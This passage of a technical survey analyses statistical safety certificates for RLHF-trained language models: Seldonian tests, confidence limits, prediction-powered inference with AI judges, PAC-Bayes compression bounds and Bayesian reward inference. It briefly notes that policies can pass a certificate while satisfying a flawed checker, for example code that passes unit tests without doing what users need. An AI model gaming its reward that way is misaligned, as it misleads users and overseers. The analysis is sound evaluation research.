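The approximation can fail badly when harm is rare and severe. Suppose one answer in 4,000 has a harm score of 50 and all the others have a score of −0.01. The expected score is slightly above zero, so with τ = 0 the policy is unsafe. With a safety set of 4,000 prompts, there is a 37% chance that no answer scores 50. In that case the scores don't vary, the t limit is −0.01, and the policy passes. The algorithm would therefore return this unsafe policy 37% of the time, although δ is 10%.

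Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version with Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume a normal distribution but requires a known range for the scores. A cost model's output has no natural limits, so a developer would have to clip it. Clipping costs to between −20 and 20 would make an answer with a cost of 50 count as 20. With that range, the margin for 4,000 prompts is 0.68, compared with 0.10 for the t limit when the standard deviation is 5.

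The 0.99% figure for 300 tests without a failure comes from the exact binomial limit, also called the Clopper–Pearson limit. This limit needs no approximation, but it works only for pass-or-fail results, so it ignores how severe a failure is. For graded scores, *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier et al., 2026) also uses the empirical Bernstein limit, which requires a known range of scores but is tighter when the scores vary little.

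The table compares the four limits at 95% confidence for a policy that gives harmful answers to 40 of 4,000 held-out prompts, a rate of 1%. All four limits assume that the test prompts are independent draws from the population of prompts the policy will receive in use.

| Limit | Scores it accepts | Further assumption | Upper limit on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t | any | average is normally distributed | 1.26% |
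| Exact binomial | pass or fail | none | 1.30% |
| Empirical Bernstein | graded | known range | 1.64% |
| Hoeffding | graded | known range | 2.94% |

For pass-or-fail results, the t limit offers too little improvement here to justify its extra assumption. For graded scores, newer limits can be tighter than Hoeffding's. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) treats each possible value of the mean as a claim to bet against. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the gambler is unlikely to multiply the starting money by 20. The 95% interval contains the values for which the money did not grow 20-fold. In an example with skewed, low-variance scores, this method gave narrower intervals than the others compared.

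Independent test results are harder to get when a policy has to handle many different tasks, because repeated runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Schnitzer and colleagues compute a lower limit on performance in each task from its runs, then count the tasks whose limits meet a required level, allowing for the chance that some limits are wrong. If the limits for 250 randomly chosen tasks all meet that level, the theorem guarantees with 99% confidence, under the confidence settings of their experiments, that the policy would meet it in at least 94% of new tasks. An auditor who knew the exact performance in each task could certify 98%. The theorem applies to any finished policy, and the number of tests it needs doesn't depend on the size of the environment. In experiments on simulated robots, the guarantees were consistent with estimates from 10 million runs per environment.

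### What the experiments tested

Chittepu and colleagues checked their theorem by running the whole procedure 30 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. Each run drew 1,000 training prompts by resampling. No run returned an unsafe policy.

Zero failures in 30 runs shows only that the failure rate is below 9.5%, at 95% confidence by the exact binomial formula. This is just enough to support a δ of 10%, which needs at least 29 runs without a failure, while a δ of 1% would need 299. The 9.5% bound is also too low, because the runs resampled the same data and so weren't fully independent.

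A bigger problem is that all 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the same procedure without the test would have had the same record. A more informative experiment would run the test on candidates that slightly exceed the safety limit and count how many pass.

The second experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 72,000 prompts and used 4,000 held-out prompts for the safety test. Chittepu and colleagues ran it once at each of five thresholds: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. Their method returned a safe policy every time, while Safe RLHF produced unsafe policies at the two strictest thresholds. This suggests that the pessimistic constraint helps, but one run per threshold can't establish a failure rate for either method.

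### A certificate against the learned cost

The theorem bounds quantity (b), the learned score, so the certificate is evidence that the policy does well by the learned objective, not that the objective is right. If the cost model gives low costs to confident but dangerous medical advice, a policy that gives such advice can pass the test, and a larger safety set will only tighten the bound on the wrong quantity. The experiments couldn't have revealed this kind of error, because they used the same cost model to determine which of the returned policies were unsafe.

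Chittepu and colleagues also asked a different model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare answers to 100 new prompts. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model from the threshold experiment, GPT-4o-mini rated their method's answer more harmless 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. If the methods were equally harmless, a gap this large would arise about one time in fifteen. The result is mild evidence that the improvement isn't specific to the cost model, though it relies on another AI system's judgement.

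The threshold is also hard to interpret because human comparisons don't fix the zero point of the cost scores. Adding 10 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well but could turn a pass into a failure. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out, so their training objective doesn't tie a cost of zero to the border between harmless and harmful.

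Even with a perfect cost model, the certificate would cover only the average cost. If 99% of answers have a cost of −10 and 1% have a cost of 50, the expected cost is −9.4, so the policy meets a threshold of −9. *SMC-ES* (2026), which designs control policies, avoids this by bounding the probability that a policy breaks a safety constraint or earns too little reward in a scenario. A developer could similarly bound the proportion of a language model's answers that exceed a cost limit, but would still rely on the learned cost model to identify them.

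### Correcting the scores with human labels

The Seldonian scheme doesn't require a learned cost. People can read the policy's answers to held-out prompts and mark the harmful ones, and the developer can bound the rate of harm directly from these labels. But human labels are expensive, and a cost model or another AI judge can score thousands of answers cheaply.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, combines the two. The judge scores a large set of N answers, and people label a separate random sample of n answers that the judge also scores. The estimate is

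(judge's average on the N answers) − (average of judge's score minus human label on the n answers).

The second term measures the judge's bias, and subtracting it removes the bias however bad the judge is. The 95% interval extends on either side of the estimate by

1.96 × √(v_d/n + v_j/N),

where v_d is the variance of the difference between the judge's score and the human label, and v_j is the variance of the judge's scores.

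For example, suppose a judge flags 260 of 10,000 answers as harmful, or 2.6%. Treating the judge's flags as correct gives a 95% interval of 2.3% to 2.9%. People then label 500 further answers and find 25 harmful. The judge flags 15 of the 500, including 13 of those 25. Its average error is (15 − 25)/500, or −2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 2.6% + 2% = 4.6%. The judge disagreed with the labellers on 14 answers, so v_d is 0.0276, and the interval is 3.1% to 6.1%. The human labels alone would give 3.1% to 6.9%. Without the judge, the auditor would need about 820 labels instead of 500 to get an interval as narrow as the corrected one.

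The raw interval is the narrowest of the three and almost certainly wrong. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023), a check by other researchers, found that prediction-powered intervals had valid coverage, while intervals computed by treating predictions as real measurements did not.

The method requires that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same distribution and that the judge has not learned from either set. For a safety test, people must therefore label answers from the policy under test, because labels on an earlier model's answers measure the judge's errors on that model. The interval formula also relies on the same normal approximation as the t limit. If these conditions hold, the certificate concerns how people would label the policy's answers, which is much closer to quantity (d), the probability of harm in use, though still limited by what the labellers notice.

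### AI judges in practice

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model under test can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. This limit matters most for the newest models, which may have no better judge available.

A poor judge can even make the estimate worse than one based on human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ reduces this risk by weighting the judge's scores, with the weight estimated from the labelled data. With enough labels, PPI++ provably never does worse than the labels alone, but with few labels the weight is itself uncertain. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed scores, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between judge and human exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of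 labels. This threshold is 0.2 for 27 labels and 0.1 for 102. The paper also finds that PPI++'s confidence intervals tend to be too narrow when the same labels are used both to set the weight and to estimate the error.

Based on simulations, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests as rules of thumb that an auditor have at least 15 human labels and a squared correlation of at least 0.4 (it is 0.43 in the example above), and discard a judge with a squared correlation below 0.2. Arawjo also warns against the common practice of reporting high agreement between judge and humans and then analysing the raw scores. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

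*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) tested prediction-powered inference on three real benchmarks, using human-verified answers for 5% of the questions. The 95% intervals contained the true value 89% to 95% of the time, which is close to the intended rate but perhaps a little low.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a harder case, a comparison of two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw grades from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. PPI++ corrected the direction, putting Gemma 3 14.9 points ahead, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 missed the true value. Of the four PPI++ intervals in this comparison, three missed, including this one. All four used the same models and subject, so the misses aren't independent, but they show that the correction can't be assumed to work when the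 judge is poor.

Fiedler also tested an older correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge marks correct, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. The corrected accuracy is

(share judged correct + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Developers can save labels by measuring the two rates once and reusing them for later models, but this works only if the judge makes the same kinds of error on every model. Mistral Large was barely better than chance at grading Gemma's biology answers and noticeably better at grading Qwen's. With shared rates, the correction put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen, a much worse result than with no correction. Developers who test a series of policies with one set of calibration labels risk the same error.

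Judges help least with rare harms. Suppose people label 500 answers and find no harm, and the judge flags none either. The estimated variance of the judge's error is then zero, which makes the interval misleadingly narrow. Angelopoulos and colleagues give finite-sample versions that avoid this problem, but without further assumptions about the judge, only human labels can reveal the harms it misses. At 95% confidence, 500 clean labels are compatible with missed harms in up to 0.6% of answers, the same limit as without a judge. Showing that harm occurs in fewer than one answer in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean human labels, however many answers the judge has scored.

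## PAC-Bayes bounds

A held-out test uses up data that could have gone into training, and a uniform bound is vacuous for a large network. PAC-Bayes bounds take a middle course. Before seeing the data, developers spread a fixed amount of weight over the possible networks, and then they train on all the data. If training arrives at a network that had a lot of weight, the bound is tight. If it arrives at one that had almost none, the bound is loose. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct": with high probability, the true error is close to the measured one.)

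### McAllester's theorem

The weights assigned before seeing the data are called the prior, P. After training, developers choose a second set of weights over the same networks, called the posterior, Q. To make each prediction, they draw a network at random from Q and use it. If Q puts all its weight on one network, they always draw that one.

David McAllester proved the first bounds of this kind in 1998 and 1999. Guedj (2026), in *On generalisation and learning*, states the usual modern form. Suppose there are n i.i.d. examples and the loss on each lies between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

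true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √([KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / (2n)).

The divergence KL(Q ‖ P) measures how far the posterior Q has moved from the prior P. With 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 2.0 percentage points when the posterior equals the prior, 7.4 points at a divergence of 100, and 22 points at a divergence of 1,000. At a divergence of about 20,000, the bound is vacuous.

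The proof has two steps. The first, called a change of measure, relates averages under Q to averages under P. For any function f of the network,

average of f under Q ≤ KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(average of exp(f) under P).

Guedj derives this result in a few lines from the fact that a divergence is never negative. The result lets us study networks drawn from P, which does not depend on the data, and then transfer the conclusion to networks drawn from the data-dependent Q.

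The second step is a concentration bound. Let f be 2n times the squared gap between a network's true error and its training error. For any one network, the average of exp(f) over random datasets is at most 2√n, by a standard calculation. Since P doesn't depend on the data, the same bound holds when we also average over networks drawn from P. A non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ over the dataset, the average of exp(f) under P is at most 2√n/δ. Putting this into the first inequality shows that the average squared gap under Q is at most [KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/(2n). The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so taking the square root gives the theorem.

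The only randomness is in the dataset and the prior. If the dataset is good, the inequality holds for all posteriors at once, so developers can choose Q by any method, including one that nobody understands.

### What the prior does

When Q puts all its probability on one network, the divergence is the logarithm of one over that network's prior probability. If the prior treats M networks equally, the divergence is ln M, and the bound is the same as the uniform bound apart from a small logarithmic term. An unequal prior gives a tighter bound when it favours the kind of network that training tends to produce.

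Suppose developers have saved 100 versions of a reward model during training and want to pick the best using 4,000 held-out comparisons. For one version chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. If they give each version a prior weight of 1%, they can choose freely among the 100, and the margin becomes 3.1 percentage points. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, describe this kind of selection as one of two practical cases of their theorem. It partly relaxes the rule that a held-out test can be used only once, provided developers fix the list of versions before the test.

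Developers must fix the prior before they see the data. If they instead put all the prior weight on the network they had just trained, the divergence would be zero and the penalty would be only 2 points, even if that network had memorised its 10,000 comparisons and got half of all new ones wrong. The proof would fail because it requires the prior P to be independent of the data. Verifying from the outside when developers chose their prior is an auditing problem.

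Apart from this condition, the prior can be anything. A bad prior loosens the bound and so gives the developers a weaker certificate, but the bound still holds at least 95% of the time, so the certificate is no less reliable for the people who depend on it. A bad Bayesian prior can make the limit too low. In the example of the 300 clean tests, a prior worth 100 earlier clean tests lowered the credible limit, and the limit was too low if that prior was unjustified.

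Guedj lists two further differences. A PAC-Bayes posterior can come from any procedure, not only from applying Bayes' rule to a prior and a statistical model of the data. A PAC-Bayes bound for i.i.d. examples also holds whatever distribution they come from, whereas a Bayesian analysis depends on the model of the data being right. But the PAC-Bayes guarantee is still a statement about coverage.

An auditor can't simply compute bounds under several priors and report the lowest. Each bound has its own 5% chance of being false, and picking the lowest makes a false one more likely to be chosen. The auditor can correct for this by dividing δ among the priors, which loosens the bounds only slightly because δ appears inside a logarithm.

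### Priors that learn from some of the data

For a long time these bounds had little use for neural networks, because nobody knew a prior that gave trained networks much probability. Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, trace the first meaningful values for deep networks to Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy in 2017. Their posterior was a distribution of networks around the trained one, made by adding random noise to its weights. If the prior is a distribution of the same width σ around the starting weights, the divergence is the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2σ². More noise therefore makes the bound tighter, as long as the noisy networks still perform well.

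Later work improved the bounds by using some of the data to choose the prior. Developers train a first network on one part of the data, centre the prior on that network, and compute the bound using only the remaining data. Guedj reports results from 2019 for small networks with on-off units. On a dataset of internet advertisements, a prior centred on random starting weights gave an upper bound on the error of 28.3% for a network whose test error was 3.8%. With a prior trained on half the data, the bound fell to 5.8% and the test error was 3.3%.

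That result is less impressive than it looks because the method requires setting aside half the data, which PAC-Bayes was supposed to avoid. A plain held-out test on the second half would also have given a valid bound for the first network. The advantage of the trained prior is that the second half can still improve the network.

Tasdighi and colleagues extend this idea by splitting the data into as many as six parts and using the posterior from each part as the prior for the next. At each stage they bound only the difference between the new error and a fraction of the previous one, because this difference varies less than either error when the two predictors are similar. They applied this to simulated walking robots controlled by an actor-critic system, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how much reward will follow. They froze a trained policy, ran it for 100 episodes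 and fitted networks to predict its return, the total discounted reward.

One of the five robot environments was tested with different amounts of data, and there six-stage bounds were about as tight as single-stage bounds that used twice as much data. For the best-trained policies, the correlation between the bound and the error on another 100 episodes was above 0.9 in almost all environments. A bound that correlates this well with error is useful for comparing policies, but it isn't necessarily tight, because a bound that was always ten times the error would correlate perfectly.

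The certificate bounds the squared error in predicting the return, so it measures how predictable a policy is, not how good it is. A robot that falls over at the same moment in every episode would get a very good certificate. The return is also calculated from the reward that the programmers wrote, so the certificate is about a known objective. The bound assumes independent examples, but successive steps of one episode resemble each other. Tasdighi and colleagues thin out the steps to reduce this problem, but this doesn't guarantee independence.

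### Counting the bits of a trained model

The most successful prior for language models has been one that favours networks with short descriptions. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used it in 2023 to compute non-vacuous bounds for language models in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Yuxuan Zhu, Rohan Alur and Daniel Kang, July 2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning and contains the strongest computed bounds of any PAC-Bayes work discussed in this section.

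Suppose that the developers start from a fixed base model and that the shortest file encoding all their changes is K bits long. The prior weight of those changes is proportional to 2^(−K). No valid file is the beginning of another, so the weights of all possible files add up to at most 1. Nobody can compute K, so Zhu, Alur and Kang use the length C of the file that their own compression scheme produces. C can't be smaller than K, so the bound may be looser but is still valid.

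With this prior, the proof is simpler than McAllester's. It divides the total allowed failure probability among the possible files in proportion to their prior weights. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin for each file, which is wider for files with smaller shares. By the union bound, the probability that any margin fails is at most the total allowed. Each extra bit of file length halves the file's share, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the numerator under the square root, where the denominator is twice the number of prompts.

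The second difficulty is that a language model answers at random, and the distribution of its answers to a training prompt depends on the model being tested. Zhu, Alur and Kang separate the randomness from the model with the Gumbel-max trick. Before the model writes anything, they draw a random number from a Gumbel distribution for every token in its vocabulary at every position in the answer. At each position, they add these numbers to the model's scores and choose the token with the highest total. The answers have exactly the same probabilities as in ordinary sampling, but the distribution of the noise doesn't depend on the model, and the prompt, the noise and the model file together determine the answer.

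They can then treat the error as the sum of two parts. One comes from having only m prompts and shrinks as 1/√m, and the other comes from drawing only n answers to each prompt and shrinks as 1/√(mn). With probability at least 1 − δ, the average reward on new prompts is at least the measured average minus

(1 + 1/√n) × √([C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)] / (2m)),

for rewards between 0 and 1. With 64 answers per prompt, the first factor is 1.125. Drawing infinitely many answers would reduce it to 1, so there is little to gain from more than 64.

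### How many bits a certificate can afford

The mathematics dataset in the study has 456,285 prompts. With 64 answers per prompt and δ = 0.05, a 1,000-bit change has a penalty of 3.1 percentage points, and a 5-million-bit change has a penalty of 219 points. The bound becomes vacuous at about 1.04 million bits, or 130 kilobytes, even for a model that answers every training prompt correctly.

As a rule of thumb, the bound excludes something only if developers can store their changes to the model in at most 2.3 bits per training prompt. To keep the penalty to 10 points, they can use only about a hundredth of that. If they changed every weight of a 4-billion-parameter model and stored each weight at 16 bits, they would need some 28 billion prompts before the bound excluded anything.

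Instead of changing every weight, developers usually train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of additional numbers that modify the original weights. Even an adapter is much too large to give a small penalty. *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, a post on Kang's blog, estimates that with 500,000 prompts, a penalty of about 0.1 requires a file of a few kilobytes. The smallest ordinary adapter for a 4-billion-parameter model is more than 500 times larger. In the post's experiments, ordinary adapters gave vacuous bounds at every level of compression.

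So Zhu, Alur and Kang certify a "student" model instead of the model that reinforcement learning produces. They first train a "teacher" with a large ordinary adapter. The teacher can be as complicated as they like because the bound depends only on the final model, the student. The student has a tiny adapter. It writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each word piece. This process, called on-policy distillation, gives the student feedback on every word piece instead of one mark per answer.

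The adapter has 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, 3,984 in all. Fixed random matrices, generated from a seed shared by all possible students, spread the effect of these numbers over the network's weights. The researchers round each number to one of five values and compress the result. The complete change takes between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, just under a kilobyte at most.

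Some choices add bits too. The researchers tried ten settings for the number of rounding values and added four bits to each file to record which one they used. By the same accounting, developers who chose among a thousand designs for the adapter would need only ten more bits, with almost no effect on the bound. However, no one can tell from the bound whether a choice has been left out.

### What the experiments certified

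The base model was Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained a separate student for each of four domains. They measured accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 training prompts, because answering every prompt 64 times would have taken too much compute. This subsampling adds 2.2 points to the penalty. The last column shows the total penalty at 95% confidence, which we calculated from the published file sizes.

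| Domain | Training prompts | Size of the change (bits) | Total penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |

These values agree with the published result that the bounds lie within 6–11% of the students' measured accuracy. The bounds also exceed the base model's accuracy by 9–51%, which shows that the model learned something in training that carries over to new prompts. The largest improvement is on database queries, where the base model gets about 5% right. These queries require an exact answer format, so part of the gain may come from learning the format.

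(The subsampling term seems slightly too small. It is valid for one student chosen before the subsample, but the researchers report the tightest bound over the ten rounding schemes. If they chose among all ten on the same subsample, the term should be 2.8 points instead of 2.2, which wouldn't change the conclusions.)

Distillation was important, because training the tiny adapter directly by reinforcement learning gave a bound that was 15% lower on average. Starting from a smaller model with 2 billion parameters and an ordinary adapter didn't help either, as the bounds were below that model's accuracy before any training. But the student keeps only 84–97% of the teacher's performance, and the certificate doesn't cover the teacher, so a developer who wants the certificate has to deploy the weaker model.

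A held-out test would have done better on these terms. The paper also proves a bound for labelled prompts not used in training. This bound is intended for testing a student in a different domain, and it has no term for the size of the file. If the researchers had set aside 4,096 prompts from the original domain, with 64 answers to each, the penalty would have been 2.4 points. The test would have used less than 1% of the data and worked for the teacher as well as the student. PAC-Bayes adds a bound on every possible student at once, which matters most when data are scarce or when developers keep reusing the same data to make revisions. It also helps explain why training generalises. If a change that fits into a kilobyte produces most of the improvement, that change is too small to store half a million memorised answers.

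However, the base model might have memorised the training questions and answers. Its 4 billion weights add no bits to the bound's complexity term because the prior treats them as given, which is valid only if the weights are independent of the training prompts. Much of the material in the four datasets was public. If the base model had seen the questions and answers in pretraining, it could do better on them than on new questions, and the bound could be false although every calculation was correct. Developers could easily overlook this way of breaking the rule that the prior must be chosen independently of the data.

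Zhu, Alur and Kang point out that many deployed models are orders of magnitude larger than theirs, and that nobody has shown that files this small can hold the improvements from training at that scale.

The most important limitation for certifying learned objectives is that the reward in all four domains was a fixed checking rule, rather than learned by inferring what people wanted. A program compared the answer with the known solution, ran the code against unit tests, or compared the results of two database queries. The bound limits how often the checker will reject an answer, so code that passes its tests without doing what the user needs counts as a success under the certificate.

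A developer could apply the theorem to a learned reward by freezing a reward model, limiting its scores to a known range and using it as the checker. The bound would be valid only if the reward model had not learned from the prompts used in the bound. It would certify quantity (b), the learned score, with the same weaknesses as a certificate on that quantity in the Seldonian scheme.

### PAC-Bayes theorems for preference reward models

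Certifying the learned objective itself requires applying PAC-Bayes to the reward model. The natural quantity to bound is (a), the comparison error, because it is a loss between 0 and 1 that developers can measure on data they already have. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 prove theorems that bear on reward models, but none easily yields a useful number.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, bound the comparison error directly. Their reward model first represents each prompt by a set of weights on objectives such as safety and helpfulness, and each answer by a set of features such as coherence. Both representations are random, with a fixed prior for each. With N training comparisons, the theorem adds the following penalty to the training error:

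√([D + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln N + 8] / (2N − 1)).

D is the divergence between the representations and their priors, summed over all training comparisons. D grows with the number of comparisons, so more data may not reduce the penalty. If the average divergence per comparison is 1, the penalty stays above 70 points however large N becomes. Moving a single feature of one answer by one standard deviation, without changing its spread, already adds 0.5 to the divergence.

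This bound can never fall below 50%, the error rate of a coin flip. Under the priors, the features of the better and worse answers have the same distribution, so the model picks the wrong winner at least half the time. To do better, it has to move away from the priors, and by Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of d can change the probability of a mistake by at most √(d/2). Averaged over the training set, the error can therefore be at most √(D/(2N)) below 50%. The penalty is always greater than √(D/(2N)), so it outweighs any reduction in training error.

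The theorem may also be invalid. McAllester's theorem requires a penalty for everything that developers choose after seeing the data. D covers the representations but not the weights of the networks that compute them, even though training fits those weights to the same comparisons.

Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning*, study process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution to, say, a mathematics problem. Their loss is the absolute difference between the model's score and a label of 1 for a good step or 0 for a bad one. This is close to quantity (a), although the labels concern single steps instead of pairs. The theorem is a standard version of McAllester's. (The last step of the printed proof doesn't lead to the stated formula, but the formula is correct.)

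When they apply the bound to one trained network, they replace the divergence with the logarithm of one over the network's prior density. But a density is not a probability, and under a continuous prior any single network has probability zero, which makes the divergence infinite. Treating the weights as stored, at finite precision, makes the divergence finite, but it is then about 11 per weight, as in the uniform bound.

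Song and colleagues acknowledge that the prior density is rarely known, and use sparsity as a substitute, assuming that error is lower when fewer weights differ from zero. They don't compute a bound. If we set the unspecified constant in their formula to 1 and use their figures for a model with 7.1 billion weights, of which 2.9% are close to zero, the bound is vacuous with fewer than 78 billion labelled steps, whereas the best-known human-labelled collection has 800,000.

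Their evidence that sparser models have lower error is also weak. Among five reward models, the sparsest had the lowest test error and the least sparse had the highest. But two of the five have identical figures, another doesn't fit the trend, and the one with the highest error is by far the smallest. They report that a search method for choosing solutions works slightly better when it takes sparsity into account, which may be useful in practice but isn't a certificate.

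They then use the limit on generalisation error in a second theorem, about how often the top-scoring solution is correct. But this theorem needs a limit on the largest error among the candidate solutions, and PAC-Bayes limits only the average error. A reward model can have a small average error but a very large error on the solution it ranks first.

Tang and colleagues go beyond the comparison error and bound the gap between a policy's measured score and its value under the true reward, with the usual divergence penalty included in both. The bound is a sum of three terms. One accounts for the limited number of prompts and answers, using PAC-Bayes with a prior over policies instead of reward models. Another accounts for the common shortcut of capping extreme values when estimating the divergence penalty.

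The remaining term covers errors in the learned reward. It multiplies the root-mean-square difference between learned and true reward, measured on the reward model's training distribution, by a factor for how far the policy has moved from that distribution. Tang and colleagues note that this difference can't normally be determined from people's pairwise choices. Using more prompts shrinks the first term but doesn't reduce the reward-error term.

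So none of these theorems provides a computed bound that would persuade an auditor that a preference reward model is better than guessing. This obstacle isn't fundamental for quantity (a), because a developer could train a reward model as a tiny adapter on a frozen language model and count its bits as Zhu, Alur and Kang did. We calculate that, at 95% confidence, the penalty for an 8,000-bit adapter would be about 21 points with 64,000 comparisons and 9.6 points with 300,000.

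It is less clear whether this would be worth the effort. With labels as noisy as those of Aouad and colleagues, even a perfect reward model would have a measured error of 33.6%, and with 300,000 comparisons its certified error would be about 43%. A held-out test with 4,000 comparisons would certify an error of about 36% without any compression.

### PROWL: the reward error as an input

A different response is to require that the error in the reward be supplied from outside. Ishikawa and Tamano (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning*, do this with a method called PROWL for medical treatment rules, which are policies that choose one of two treatments for each patient. The data contain a recorded reward R, such as a score for the patient's recovery, but what matters is the true reward R*, which nobody has recorded.

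PROWL requires a certificate U, which assigns a number to each patient, treatment and recorded reward R such that the true reward R* is never less than R − U. It replaces the recorded reward with R − U, or with zero if R − U is negative, and searches for a rule that does well by this cautious reward. Since the true reward is at least as high, a lower limit on a rule's value under the cautious reward is also a lower limit on its value under the true reward.

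PAC-Bayes then deals with the limited number of patients. If every treatment has a probability of at least ε for every patient, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true value of a randomised rule Q is at least its measured cautious value minus

(2/ε − 1) × ([KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(1/δ)] / (ηn) + η/8),

where η is a positive number chosen in advance. In a trial that assigns treatments by a fair coin, ε is 0.5 and the first factor is 3. With 4,000 patients, a divergence of 10 and a good choice of η, the penalty is about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Ishikawa and Tamano also show that the posterior with the best bound multiplies each rule's prior weight by an exponential function of its measured value. This resembles Bayes' rule, with the measured value in place of a statistical model of the data.

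This bound is on the policy's value under the true reward, which is one of the two terms in the policy loss, quantity (c). Bounding the loss itself would also require an upper limit on the value the best policy could achieve. The bound is still a stronger kind of statement than a bound on comparison error, and a developer can compute it once U is known.

In the simulations, the program that generated the patients also supplied a valid U. When the recorded reward was misleading for some patients, standard methods chose worse rules as the uncertainty increased, while PROWL's rules remained good. A version of PROWL with U set to zero deteriorated the most. PROWL's advantage over the standard methods therefore depended on information that a real hospital wouldn't have.

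For real data, Ishikawa and Tamano used a trial of electronic alerts for acute kidney injury, in which the analysts chose U. The recorded reward gives 0.60 for surviving, 0.25 for avoiding dialysis and 0.15 for avoiding a worsening of the injury, all within 14 days. They then let these weights vary by up to 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and used the least favourable combination for each patient as the cautious reward. A patient who survives without dialysis but whose injury worsens has a recorded reward of 0.85 and a cautious reward of 0.80, so U is 0.05. A patient who dies without dialysis or a worsening of the injury has rewards of 0.40 and 0.30, so U is 0.10.

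This U covers disagreement about how much the three outcomes matter, within the limits the analysts chose, but it doesn't cover outcomes they left out. A patient who dies on day 15 counts as a survivor, with no allowance for the mistake. A doctor could still examine the weights and the ranges and object to them, which no one can do with the weights of a neural network.

The third possibility is to estimate U from a separate calibration sample. If the estimated U is valid with probability 95%, and the PAC-Bayes bound also has 95% confidence, the combined guarantee holds with probability at least 90%. But the calibration data must contain enough information about the true reward to show that R − U never exceeds that reward, even for rare patients. For a language model, someone would have to bound how much the reward model overrates any answer the policy might give. In the example with 100 possible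 answers, where the learned objective ranked the worst one first, a valid U would have to be large for that answer, and anyone who knew this could correct the reward instead.

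## Credible bounds from a posterior over reward functions

PROWL requires someone to supply a limit on the error in the reward. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a posterior over reward functions from demonstrations, using a prior and a model of how people choose. This posterior gives a credible bound on policy loss, quantity (c). After one demonstration, the bound can be far tighter than a worst-case bound, but it can be false if the prior or the model of human choice is wrong.

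### Weighting reward functions by the evidence

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced the method in 2007, and Brown and Niekum built their bound on it. A reward function gets more weight the more probable it makes the demonstrator's actions. For a candidate reward R, let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally from then on. Under the softmax model of choice, the demonstrator takes action a with probability

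P(a | s, R) = exp(c × Q(s, a)) / (sum of exp(c × Q(s, b)) over all available actions b).

With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with action values in place of rewards and an extra factor c, the rationality parameter. At c = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as c grows they choose the best action more reliably. If one of two actions has a value 0.1 higher, the demonstrator chooses it 73% of the time at c = 10 and more than 99.99% of the time at c = 100.

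The likelihood of R is the product of these probabilities over all the recorded actions. Multiplying this likelihood by the prior weight of R gives the posterior weight, up to a constant factor. Brown and Niekum use a uniform prior over all lists of feature weights whose absolute values add up to one.

This posterior has no simple formula, so the method samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The procedure starts from one set of reward weights and proposes a small random change. It then computes the best policy for the new weights and uses that policy's action values to calculate the likelihood of the demonstrations. If the demonstrations are more probable under the new weights, the procedure moves there. If they are only a third as probable, it moves with probability one third and otherwise stays where it is. In the long run, it visits each region of weights in proportion to that region's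 posterior probability.

Brown and Niekum run 10,000 steps and discard the first 100. Neighbouring steps resemble each other, so they keep only every 20th of the rest, which leaves 495 sampled rewards. They also delete repeated state–action pairs from the demonstrations, because they found the likelihood sensitive to pairs that occurred much more often than others. This is a reasonable fix, but the samples then don't come from the exact posterior of the softmax model, in which ten identical choices are stronger evidence than one.

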